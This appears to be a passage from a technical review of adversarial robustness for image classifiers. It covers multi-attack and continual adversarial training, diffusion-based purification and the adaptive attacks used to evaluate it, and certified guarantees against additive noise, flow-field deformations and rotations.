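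Surprisingly, the AlexNet version in the table resists stAdv better than a network trained on stAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that the AlexNet version had seen larger changes during training. When they doubled the stAdv training budget, the stAdv-trained network's accuracy at the original budget rose from 53.9% to 76.1%. The protection that perceptual training provides depends just as strongly on its budget. When they enforced the distance limit strictly during training, accuracy under stAdv fell from 46.4% to 17.9%, while accuracy under L∞ noise rose from 30.2% to 35.7%. Someone who doesn't know which deformations the network will face could easily set the limit too low.

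The evaluation was adaptive in that LPA targets the set of changes the defence is meant to cover. LPA reduced the better ImageNet network's accuracy to 2.4% when it used a distance other than the network's own. When it used the defended network's own distance, accuracy was between 39.6% and 53.8%, so a test with that distance alone would have hidden the weakness. The researchers used AutoAttack for the L∞ and L2 attacks and a 200-step search for stAdv.

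At this budget, viewers called 27% of LPA's pairs different, more than for stAdv or L∞ noise at their medium budgets. At half the budget, they called 14% different, and the attack still succeeded on 76.5% of pictures against a perceptually trained network. Training on perceptual distance gives moderate protection against both noise and deformations, but many nearly invisible changes still fool the network.

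### Preparing for attacks nobody has named

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Sihui Dai and two co-authors proposed training on one attack while making the network steadier in general. Their penalty, variation regularisation, adds to the loss the largest distance between the logits of any two attacked versions of a picture. On a CIFAR-10 network trained only on L2 noise, the strongest setting reported raised accuracy under the union of all attacks tested from 0.33% to 9.25%, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.49% to 85.75%.

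In 2025, Dai and colleagues retested the same penalty alongside their own, which penalizes the distance between clean and attacked logits. The older penalty raised an L∞-trained network's accuracy under stAdv, which was not used in training, to 18.98%, about as much as the newer one did. Training on stAdv itself raises that accuracy far more, so a defender who learns of a new attack still has reason to retrain.

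### Adding new attacks to a trained network

Retraining from scratch for every new attack is slow. In continual robust training, Dai and colleagues first train a network on L2 noise for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tune it for ten passes each time a new attack appears. In their main experiment, they introduced stAdv first, then L∞ noise, then recolouring.

The simplest procedure fine-tunes on the newest attack only. A second procedure, adapted from Croce and Hein, also replays earlier attacks. It picks one attack for each batch of pictures, with a probability proportional to the network's recent loss under it. If the losses under two attacks are 0.6 and 0.2, it picks the first three times as often. A third procedure adds the newer logit penalty at every stage. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under L∞ noise at 8/255 and under stAdv:

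| After training on | Newest only: L∞ | Newest only: stAdv | Replay: L∞ | Replay: stAdv | Replay and penalty: L∞ | Replay and penalty: stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | 28.41% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 2.08% | 34.00% | 48.23% |
| + stAdv | 6.09% | 54.50% | 14.38% | 54.27% | 15.36% | 65.14% |
| + L∞ noise | 41.63% | 11.17% | 33.38% | 48.07% | 36.59% | 61.55% |
| + recolouring | 29.60% | 3.93% | 36.02% | 44.81% | 36.39% | 58.50% |

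Without replay, the network loses most of its robustness to L∞ noise when it trains on stAdv, then loses most of its robustness to stAdv when it trains on L∞ noise. Replay prevents most of the second loss. The penalty mainly improves robustness to stAdv, even in the first row, before the network has trained on any deformation.

The additive-attack figures come from AutoAttack and the stAdv figures from a 20-step gradient search, both run on the defended networks. The additive results are therefore more reliable than the deformation results, especially with the penalty, which may make the stAdv search less effective.

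The next table compares five ways of training on all four attacks. The union is over all four, and the hours for the step-by-step methods are the sum of their stages:

| Method | Clean | Mean over four attacks | Union | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, max | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |
| From scratch, average | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.6 |
| From scratch, random choice | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.2 |
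| Step by step, max | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.8 |
| Step by step, replay and penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.9 |

The penalty doubles the length of the first training, so it saves no time overall compared with fine-tuning by the max scheme. It saves time later, when the model is updated after a new attack appears. The last update took 3.35 hours with replay and the penalty, against 8.45 hours with the max scheme. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch beat the step-by-step approach, and Dai and colleagues leave open which is better in general.

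Choosing attacks at random worked about as well here as averaging them and took a quarter of the time. In earlier tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, however, random choice left networks with almost no robustness to stAdv. Those tests used different networks and an L2 budget twice as large, but neither group investigated why random choice sometimes fails.

Researchers are still studying how to choose the attack for each training batch. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that networks trained from scratch often resist some attacks better than others, which is why fine-tuning is now common. It treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns from repeated trials which option gives the best results. *TaFD* (2026), a more recent defence against mixed types of attack, separates a picture's coarse and fine detail. On CIFAR-10,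 the best network in the comparison by Dai and colleagues still misclassified more than six pictures in ten when the attacker could choose among four known attacks.

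## Cleaning the image before it is classified

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged, so a defender can add it to a network already in use without retraining. But most purifiers work by removing noise, which a deformed image may not contain.

### A blur, and an attacker who knows about it

One simple way to clean an image is to blur it by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Xiao and colleagues applied this blur to pictures that stAdv had deformed to fool classifiers that didn't use it. Accuracy rose from near zero to between 59.00% and 79.71% on the three MNIST networks, and to 45.12% and 50.12% on the two CIFAR-10 networks. They put the recovery at around 70% for FGSM pictures and 80% for Carlini-Wagner ones, and conclude that deformations survive the blur better than additive changes do. The CIFAR-10 results fit that conclusion, but the MNIST results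 overlap with those for additive attacks.

Blurring should work better on added noise than on deformation, as a row of six pixels illustrates. If an attacker adds 0.1 and −0.1 to alternate pixels, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours shrinks these changes to about 0.03. If the attacker instead shifts the edge in 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 one pixel to the left, the same blur softens the edge but leaves it one pixel too far left. The result is 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1, 1, whereas blurring the original row gives 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1.

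The blur still restored the correct label for about half or more of the deformed pictures, probably because stAdv stops just across the decision boundary, where almost any change can move a picture back to the correct side.

Xiao and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, in which they treated the blur as the first layer of the network and let stAdv attack the combination. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Because a blur is a fixed weighted average, the gradient can be computed through it, and stAdv only has to find a deformation that still fools the classifier after blurring. The blur therefore stops many attacks only when the attacker doesn't know about it.

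### Adding noise and taking it away again

Stronger purifiers use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Image generators start such a model on pure noise and let it remove the noise step by step until a picture appears. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which starts from the attacked picture x instead. It first adds noise:

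noisy picture = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noising time t* increases from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the result.

At t* = 0.1, the setting for the main CIFAR-10 test, α is about 0.90 under the usual noise schedule. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 changes each pixel by at most about 0.03. The noise hides the changes to single pixels, and the model fills in fine detail typical of photographs. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always makes the distributions of clean and attacked pictures more alike.

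That proof doesn't show that the denoised picture is close to the original. A second theorem limits the distance between the two, but the limit is the perturbation's size plus terms that grow with t*, and such a limit can never reach zero, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM*. The noise also hides the perturbation less well than their relative sizes suggest, because random changes mostly cancel out. For a linear classifier with weights of equal size, an 8/255 perturbation of all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture moves the score about ten times as far as the noise typically does.

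A warped outline is harder to remove. Moving a strong edge can change the brightness by 0.5 or more along its whole length, so the displaced edge remains visible through the added noise. The diffusion model then restores a sharp edge in the wrong place, because a slightly bent wing or ear still looks plausible. Adding enough noise to hide the outline would also hide the rest of the object.

DiffPure's results partly fit this account. The best noising time was 0.075 against L∞ noise and 0.15 against stAdv, which adds nearly twice as much noise. At a compromise setting of 0.125, a CIFAR-10 network was 88.2% accurate on clean pictures, 70.0% under L∞ noise at 8/255 and 55.0% under stAdv. The stAdv figure was surprisingly good, slightly above the 53.9% that Laidlaw and colleagues measured for a network trained on stAdv itself. This may be because stAdv often jumbles pixels within small regions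 and noise can hide this, or because the attack was too weak.

### Better gradients, lower scores

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient through the whole purifier, which may run its network a hundred times per picture. Ordinary software stores every intermediate result and soon runs out of memory. The noise also differs from run to run, so a perturbation that defeats one run may fail in the next. Attackers handle the randomness by averaging the gradient over several runs, usually 20. The memory problem took longer to solve, and DiffPure's measured robustness fell as the solutions improved. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ noise at 8/255, with two sizes of wide ResNet as the classifier:

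| Year | How the attack obtained the gradient | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged | 81.40% | – |
| 2022 | Solved a second equation that retraces the denoising (the adjoint method) | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| 2023 | Computed it through a shortened purifier with fewer denoising steps | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| 2024 | Computed it exactly | – | 45.83% |
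| 2026 | Computed it exactly | 41.76% | – |

The 2022 figures come from Nie and colleagues. The shortened purifier comes from Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They also ran PGD with the adjoint gradient and measured 74.38% on the smaller classifier, so nearly all of the drop to 46.84% came from the better gradient. Li and colleagues computed exact gradients by storing only the image after each denoising step and recalculating everything else when needed.

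Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, did the same and also changed how they counted successes. They saved each attacked picture, purified it 50 times and used the combined prediction. If a tester counts a success as soon as one random purification fails, the attack looks stronger than it is. DiffAttack, an earlier attack, was reported to lower DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but with 50 purifications per picture it was 61.57%. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255, exact gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 22%, compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

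None of the three later groups repeated the stAdv test, so the 55.0% figure still depends on the 2022 methods and is probably too high.

The first row of the table shows that a shortcut can work on one purifier and fail on another. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a mean filter returns something close to its input, so an attacker loses little by ignoring the filter when computing the gradient. A diffusion purifier changes even clean pictures considerably, so the same shortcut gives a misleading gradient.

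Evidence also suggests that diffusion purifiers mostly don't restore the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that they usually smooth a perturbation rather than reverse it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who doesn't face the purifier's randomness, and concluded that most of the protection comes from this randomness, which makes effective attack directions hard to find.

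This kind of protection is still useful against an attacker who cannot compute gradients. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on photographs of house numbers with three attacks that only query the defended model and one that reuses adversarial images made against an undefended model. DiffPure averaged 92.20% accuracy, compared with 81.38% for the best adversarially trained network.

Lee and Kim found that purifying images before classification lowered the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had earlier reported that this combination improved robustness, but Lee and Kim attacked it with better gradients.

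Testing purifiers properly is still difficult. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested recent diffusion purifiers on web pages, using pixel changes and exact gradients. Running the attack longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another.

### Training a purifier on attacked pictures

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has never encountered an attack. Li and colleagues fine-tuned such a model to turn noisy attacked pictures into clean ones, using only L∞ perturbations. They call the result ADBM and compared it with DiffPure and with the adversarially trained network that did best under L∞ noise:

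| Defence (CIFAR-10) | L∞ (8/255) | L1 (12) | L2 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L∞ noise | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Purification provides much less protection against L∞ noise but generalizes far better to other additive budgets. It may not generalize to deformations, because the purification model ADBM is trained to treat every attacked image as a clean image plus noise.

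A purifier can also learn from several kinds of attack. In 2021, Dawei Zhou and colleagues proposed a denoiser that extracts attack-invariant features, which stay the same whichever attack has altered the picture, and rebuilds the picture from them. They tested it on pixel and spatial attacks and reported better protection than earlier methods, including against kinds of attack it had not trained on. Lee and Kim's results give a reason to retest such claims. With DISCO, another network that predicts clean pixel colours, accuracy was 47.18% when the attack ignored the purifier's gradient and 0% when the attack used it.

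### Estimating the picture and the deformation together

NAPPure, which Nan and colleagues published in October 2025, treats a deformed picture as the product of two unknowns: a clean picture x and a flow field τ. It looks for the most probable pair given the attacked picture x_adv. By Bayes' rule, this means maximising

log p(x) + log p(τ) + log p(x_adv given x and τ)

NAPPure turns the three terms into a loss that it can minimise:

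‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁‖τ‖² + λ₂‖x_adv − x∘(id + τ)‖²

D is a diffusion model's denoiser and σn is random noise. The first term measures how far the denoiser's output is from x when its input is x plus this noise. It is small for typical pictures, so it is used in place of the image likelihood. The second term is the prior on the flow field and penalises large displacements. The third is the reconstruction error, which is zero if deforming x by τ gives exactly the picture the defender received.

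The search runs as follows:

1. Set x to the attacked picture and every displacement in τ to zero.
2. Add fresh noise to x, compute the loss and take a gradient step on x.
3. Take a gradient step on τ, using only the second and third terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 500 times, and pass x to the classifier.

Suppose the defender receives the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. It could be an untouched picture, or the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 shifted by one pixel. Both explanations give zero reconstruction error, and the prior on the flow favours the first. NAPPure will undo the shift only if the second row is sufficiently more typical under the diffusion model. This should work for a traffic sign with a buckled rim, since real signs are regular, but less well for a cat with a slightly longer ear.

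In the same framework, an ordinary purifier puts no constraint on the perturbation. If the perturbation is additive and may have any size, every candidate x fits the attacked image perfectly, because the perturbation can account for any difference between them. Only the image likelihood then matters, and nothing prevents x from drifting towards another class. An earlier method called LM, which Nan and colleagues used as a baseline, maximises that likelihood alone.

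### NAPPure's results

Nan and colleagues tested 512 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. The deformation attack limited each component of the flow field to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on GTSRB, presumably in pixels, and then smoothed the field. The additive budgets were 8/255 and 24/255. The adversarially trained networks had trained on the same kind of attack that they faced in the test. The table gives robust accuracy:

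| Defence | CIFAR-10, deformation | CIFAR-10, additive | GTSRB, deformation | GTSRB, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.56% | 3.12% |
| Adversarial training | 14.25% | 35.35% | 19.72% | 47.85% |
| LM | 13.09% | 70.12% | 8.79% | 79.07% |
| DiffPure | 23.06% | 79.10% | 21.88% | 60.74% |
| NAPPure, told the type of attack | 48.24% | 82.81% | 51.37% | 83.20% |
| NAPPure, not told the type | 25.39% | 76.56% | 37.37% | 66.40% |

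The two ordinary purifiers did far better against noise than against deformations, as expected from the argument about displaced edges. NAPPure, which models the deformation, was more than twice as accurate as DiffPure on deformed images from both datasets. It was less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, with 84.38% compared with DiffPure's 89.26%.

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 depends on knowing the type of attack. The version that works without this information combines four transformations (noise, blur, a pasted patch and deformation) and learns a weight for each. Under deformation, it beats DiffPure by 2.33 points on CIFAR-10, or 12 images out of 512, which could be chance, and by over 15 points on GTSRB. It also did best when an attacker combined weaker forms of all four transformations, with 54.49% accuracy on GTSRB, compared with 37.10% for the main version and 30.00% for DiffPure.

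On ImageNet the benefit was smaller. Under deformation, NAPPure was 21.48% accurate, LM 17.97% and DiffPure 7.81%.

Accuracy on deformed traffic signs ranged from 4% to 57% depending on the weights λ₁ and λ₂. NAPPure introduces its own distortions if λ₁ is too small and leaves the original distortion in place if λ₁ is too large. Nan and colleagues chose the weights separately for each dataset and type of attack. They also varied the number of rounds, from 500 for deformations on CIFAR-10 to 20 for noise. A defender facing an unfamiliar attack can't tune the method this way.

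The adversarial training baseline was also weak. It was only 35.35% accurate under L∞ noise on CIFAR-10, while Dai and colleagues measured about 51% for their L∞-trained networks at the same budget. The comparison therefore doesn't show that purification beats good adversarial training.

### Did the attack go through the purifier?

The most serious doubt concerns the attack. Nan and colleagues say it is a white-box attack using APGD-CE, one of the self-tuning versions of PGD in AutoAttack. They don't explain, in the paper or its appendix, how the gradient passed through up to 500 rounds of purification, or whether the attack averaged over the random noise.

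Each round of such a purifier is itself a gradient step, roughly

new x = x − η · (gradient of the purifier's loss at x)

where η is the step size. To differentiate through this step, the attacker needs the derivative of a gradient, that is, second derivatives of the loss. An attack that treats the gradient as a constant misses how the correction depends on the picture. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, found that this mistake can severely inflate the measured robustness of purifiers that optimise the picture, as NAPPure does.

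Two results suggest that the attack was too weak. First, DiffPure's accuracy of 79.10% under L∞ noise is close to the 81.40% that Nie and colleagues measured with the crudest gradient, and far above the 41.76% that Du and colleagues measured with exact gradients. Nan and colleagues had replaced DiffPure's diffusion model with a newer one, but that seems unlikely to explain the 37-point gap. Second, in the tuning on deformed traffic signs made to fool the undefended classifier, NAPPure's best accuracy was 57%. Its accuracy under the supposedly white-box attack was only about six points lower, at 51.37%. With the 3 × 3 blur, by contrast, giving the attacker knowledge of the defence raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

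NAPPure's design may also cause it to preserve some perturbations. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers its output to stay similar to the input. Under a weak attack, accuracy was about 75% with or without steering. Under a stronger attack, accuracy was 38.44% without steering but 6.88% with one form of steering, presumably because staying close to the input also keeps the perturbation. NAPPure's reconstruction term similarly ties its output to the input, but through a flow field that can absorb part of the change.

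*TARO* is also the name of Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier, which combines denoised versions of a picture from several noise levels. Strong noise leaves a smooth overall structure with less of the perturbation, while weak noise preserves detail. They tested it on additive attacks whose gradients pass through the purifier's optimisation. It improved on earlier diffusion purifiers under L∞ noise, but smoother, more widely spread L2 perturbations were harder to remove. They also cite DiffBreak, a 2025 study in which perturbations that vary slowly across the picture made standard diffusion purification collapse. Smooth deformations typically vary slowly too, so NAPPure's lead over DiffPure could well be real, even if a stronger attack would lower both scores.

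## Mathematical guarantees against each kind

DiffPure's measured robustness fell as attackers found better gradients. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget, so it doesn't depend on the quality of an attack.

### What a proof adds to a failed attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under any given attack. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both limits in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained to be easy to certify, had 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 65.08% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about three points.

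An ordinary network trained against PGD did better under AutoAttack, with 72.41%. But the proof failed on all of the first ten pictures within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Nobody knows how far below 72.41% the network's true robust accuracy lies, though the failed proofs don't show that it is vulnerable. Making a network certifiable also lowers its clean accuracy. The certifiable network reached 79.21%, against 88.67% for the ordinary one, and at 8/255 the gap is almost 20 points.

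### Bounds for additive changes

The simplest proof method is interval bound propagation. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and ε is 0.1, its value under attack lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron that computes 2a − b from two such pixels then lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The verifier, the program that searches for the proof, repeats this arithmetic layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the correct label's lowest possible logit exceeds the highest possible logit of every other label.

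Interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between neurons. If two neurons both equal a, and a lies in an interval of width 0.2, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow with the network's depth. Better verifiers bound each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons, and split the cases these bounds leave undecided into smaller ones. An exact answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

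Engineers therefore train networks to be easier to verify. AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' method, minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The first penalises the network for differing from an adversarially trained teacher on PGD examples, and the second is the loss at the interval bounds. Oddly, training with loose interval bounds gives better certified networks than training with tighter bounds, possibly because tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly, so it is harder to minimise.

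Another kind of proof relies on a limit on how fast the logits can change. If a two-class network's score f(x) never changes by more than K times the L2 distance between two images, no perturbation with L2 norm smaller than |f(x)|/K can change the label. It is hard to keep K small without badly hurting the network's performance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network from layers that never increase distances, so K is 1, and scaled it to two billion weights.

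The table gives recent results for both kinds of proof. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and SortNet is an older network built on the same principle as LipNeXt.

| Budget | Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.3 | MNIST | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| L∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| L∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
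| L∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| L∞ 1/255 | TinyImageNet | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| L2 36/255 (0.14) | CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| L2 108/255 (0.42) | CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| L2 1 | ImageNet | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

SortNet's lead at 8/255 is typical of networks with a built-in limit on their rate of change, which are the undisputed leaders at that budget according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

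### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts no conditions on the network. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent label. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this majority vote can't change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

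Nobody can compute p exactly, so the defender estimates a lower limit from a sample. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used 10,000 noisy copies and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the defender can only conclude that p is at least 0.9993, so R can't exceed about 3.2σ. Their ImageNet results show this cut-off. Each copy passed through a diffusion denoiser before classification, much as in DiffPure but in a single step:

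| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

More noise extends the certificate but makes every picture harder to recognise. The last row shows Sun and colleagues' method, in which a second smoothed network picks σ for each picture. The proof still holds because they also certify that the choice of σ stays the same throughout the certified radius.

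At a radius of 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet pictures as LipNeXt. That radius is still small, since an attacker who spread it evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph would change each value by about 0.0026, less than 1/255.

### Bounding every pixel of a deformed picture

*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) presented the first certificates against free flow fields. The attacker may move each pixel's lookup point by at most δ, measured along each axis separately in the main experiments. The displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ along each axis, which turns stAdv's smoothness penalty into a fixed limit.

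The verifier starts by finding the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can reach. Under bilinear interpolation, the brightness between four neighbouring pixels has the form

A + Bv + Cw + Dvw

where v and w are the horizontal and vertical positions. Along either axis this is a straight line, so the extremes lie at corners. For δ = 0.5, the lookup point can reach a square that the pixel grid cuts into four smaller squares, and the verifier only has to compare the brightness at their nine corners.

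These bounds are exact for greyscale images when the flow field has no smoothness limit. Each pixel then moves independently, so every combination of pixel values within the bounds has a flow field that produces it. For colour images the bounds are slightly too wide, because a single displacement sets all three of a pixel's colour values.

The verifier can then treat the attack as additive, with a different interval for each pixel. But many of the images within those intervals require neighbouring pixels to move in opposite directions, which a smooth deformation can't do. These images may still cause the proof to fail.

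### A network with two pixels

An example from Ruoss and colleagues shows how γ removes such pictures. Two neighbouring pixels have the values x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. Moving the lookup points by up to half a pixel lets x₀ range from 0 to 0.25, and x₁ from 0.25 to 0.75. Multiplying out the network's weights gives the correct label's lead over the wrong one:

lead = max(2x₀ − x₁ + 0.25, 0) + max(x₁ − x₀ − 0.125, 0)

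For the undeformed picture the lead is 0.375. To find a lower limit, the verifier drops the first term, which is never negative, and uses

lead ≥ x₁ − x₀ − 0.125

The worst values are x₁ = 0.25 and x₀ = 0.25. They give −0.125, so the proof fails.

To reach those values, x₁ has to look half a pixel to the left and x₀ half a pixel to the right. These displacements differ by a whole pixel, four times what γ allows. The verifier therefore bounds each pixel by a straight line in its horizontal displacement, v for x₀ and w for x₁:

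x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w

It then looks for the worst pair of displacements that differ by at most γ:

| | v | w | Highest x₀ | Lowest x₁ | Lower limit on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the smoothness limit | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| With γ = 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

With the smoothness limit the lead stays positive, so the proof succeeds.

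Without γ, the lines also give −0.125, so they would not have helped on their own. The first failure produced a negative number because the verifier dropped a term of the formula. If it keeps both terms, the lead never falls below 0.125 for any values within the pixel bounds, so the failure does not mean that a jagged deformation fools this network.

For this reason, the researchers used two verifiers. DeepPoly, which produced the limits above, is fast but approximate. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) treats every "max" exactly but is much slower, and they limited it to five minutes per picture.

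### Certified rates for flow fields

The tests used 100 images from each dataset. The MNIST network in the table was trained on PGD-style flow fields with δ = 0.5, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained on additive noise of 8/255.

| δ (pixels) | γ | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, MILP | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | CIFAR-10, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No limit | 51% | 97% | 51% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78% | 98% | 53% | 60% |
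| 0.3 | 0.001 | 92% | 98% | 58% | 73% |
| 0.4 | No limit | 6% | 89% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40% | 91% | 37% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 77% | 99% | 43% | 58% |
| 0.5 | No limit | 0% | 76% | 29% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% | 85% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 35% | 89% | 33% | 48% |

On MNIST, the choice of verifier matters more than the smoothness limit. At δ = 0.4 without a smoothness limit, DeepPoly certifies 6% of the digits and MILP certifies 89% for the same network and attack.

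The rows with γ = 0.001 cover very little beyond plain shifts, because even pixels at opposite corners of an MNIST digit can differ in displacement by only about 0.05 pixels along each axis. The rows with γ = 0.1 are more informative, because the displacement can change from one extreme to the other within ten pixels.

The CIFAR-10 network is only 43.57% accurate on clean pictures, so a rate of 73% can't be a share of all test pictures. It is probably a share of the pictures the network classifies correctly. If so, the 42% rate at δ = 0.4 without a smoothness limit corresponds to about 18% of all test pictures.

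A larger CIFAR-10 network reached 89% at δ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, but its clean accuracy was 27.70% and MILP took nearly 20 minutes per picture on average. Ruoss and colleagues did not try to certify ImageNet networks because they knew of none that was both accurate and easy to certify. Computing the pixel bounds takes only a fraction of a second, even for photographs that large.

### How far an additive certificate reaches

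One of the MNIST networks in the same tests had trained against L∞ noise of 0.3. Without a smoothness limit, MILP certified these shares of digits:

| Largest displacement (pixels) | Limit on the length of the displacement (T-norm) | Limit along each axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 5% |

The high certification rates at 0.3 pixels fit the estimate that an L∞ budget of 0.3 covers about 0.3 pixels of movement across a sharp edge. Almost no images are certified at 0.9 pixels, which is still less movement than ADef needed on average to fool undefended MNIST networks. Since the bounds are exact here, nearly every failure to certify means that some flow field fools the network, except when the run hit the time limit. Many of those fields may be jagged enough to notice.

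Additive certificates for photographs cover even less movement. Where brightness changes by 0.5 per pixel, an L∞ certificate at 8/255 covers a shift of only 0.06 pixels, and one at 2/255 covers 0.016. Covering a one-pixel shift would require a certificate at 0.5, which no useful classifier could have.

L2 certificates have the same problem. Moving one such edge, 16 pixels long, by one pixel changes 48 colour values by 0.5 each, an L2 distance of about 3.5. LipNeXt's largest radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.42, which covers a shift of about an eighth of a pixel. It would cover even less in a real photograph, which has many more edges.

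### Rotations are easier to certify

The most recent deformation certificates cover larger movements by allowing fewer kinds of deformation. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (*Certified geometric robustness*, 2026) use a tool named Super-DeepG to certify robustness to rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

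For a rotation, the tool bounds each pixel's brightness between two linear functions of the angle. It rotates the image by a few sample angles, fits the two lines to the results, and moves them apart by the most that the brightness could change between samples. Because the bounds for all pixels depend on the same angle, the verifier can track how the pixels change together, which it couldn't do with a separate interval for each pixel.

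The linear bounds are tight when the range of angles is small. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, the tool certified 86% of 100 digits when it split the range into steps of six degrees, and 98% with steps of one degree. A 30-degree rotation moves the corners of a digit image by about ten pixels, roughly 11 times the largest δ in the flow-field tests. On CIFAR-10, the tool certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, on a network with 74% clean accuracy.

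The tool's main advance is speed, which makes it feasible to certify larger pictures. Its MNIST proof took 0.4 seconds per picture, against 211 seconds for DeepG, the 2019 method it builds on. On a TinyImageNet network with no special training for rotations, it certified 18% of pictures for rotations of up to five degrees. These guarantees do not cover a free flow field, where every pixel has its own displacement.

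### Smoothing over random flow fields

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, adapted randomised smoothing to deformations. Instead of adding noise to pixel values, they displace every pixel at random, classify many such jumbled copies and average the network's outputs. The label with the highest average can't change for any flow field ψ with

‖ψ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the average outputs for the winning label and the runner-up. With two labels, the right-hand side reduces to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), the additive formula. The proof carries over because smoothing makes the output change slowly with whatever quantity receives the noise, here the pixel positions.

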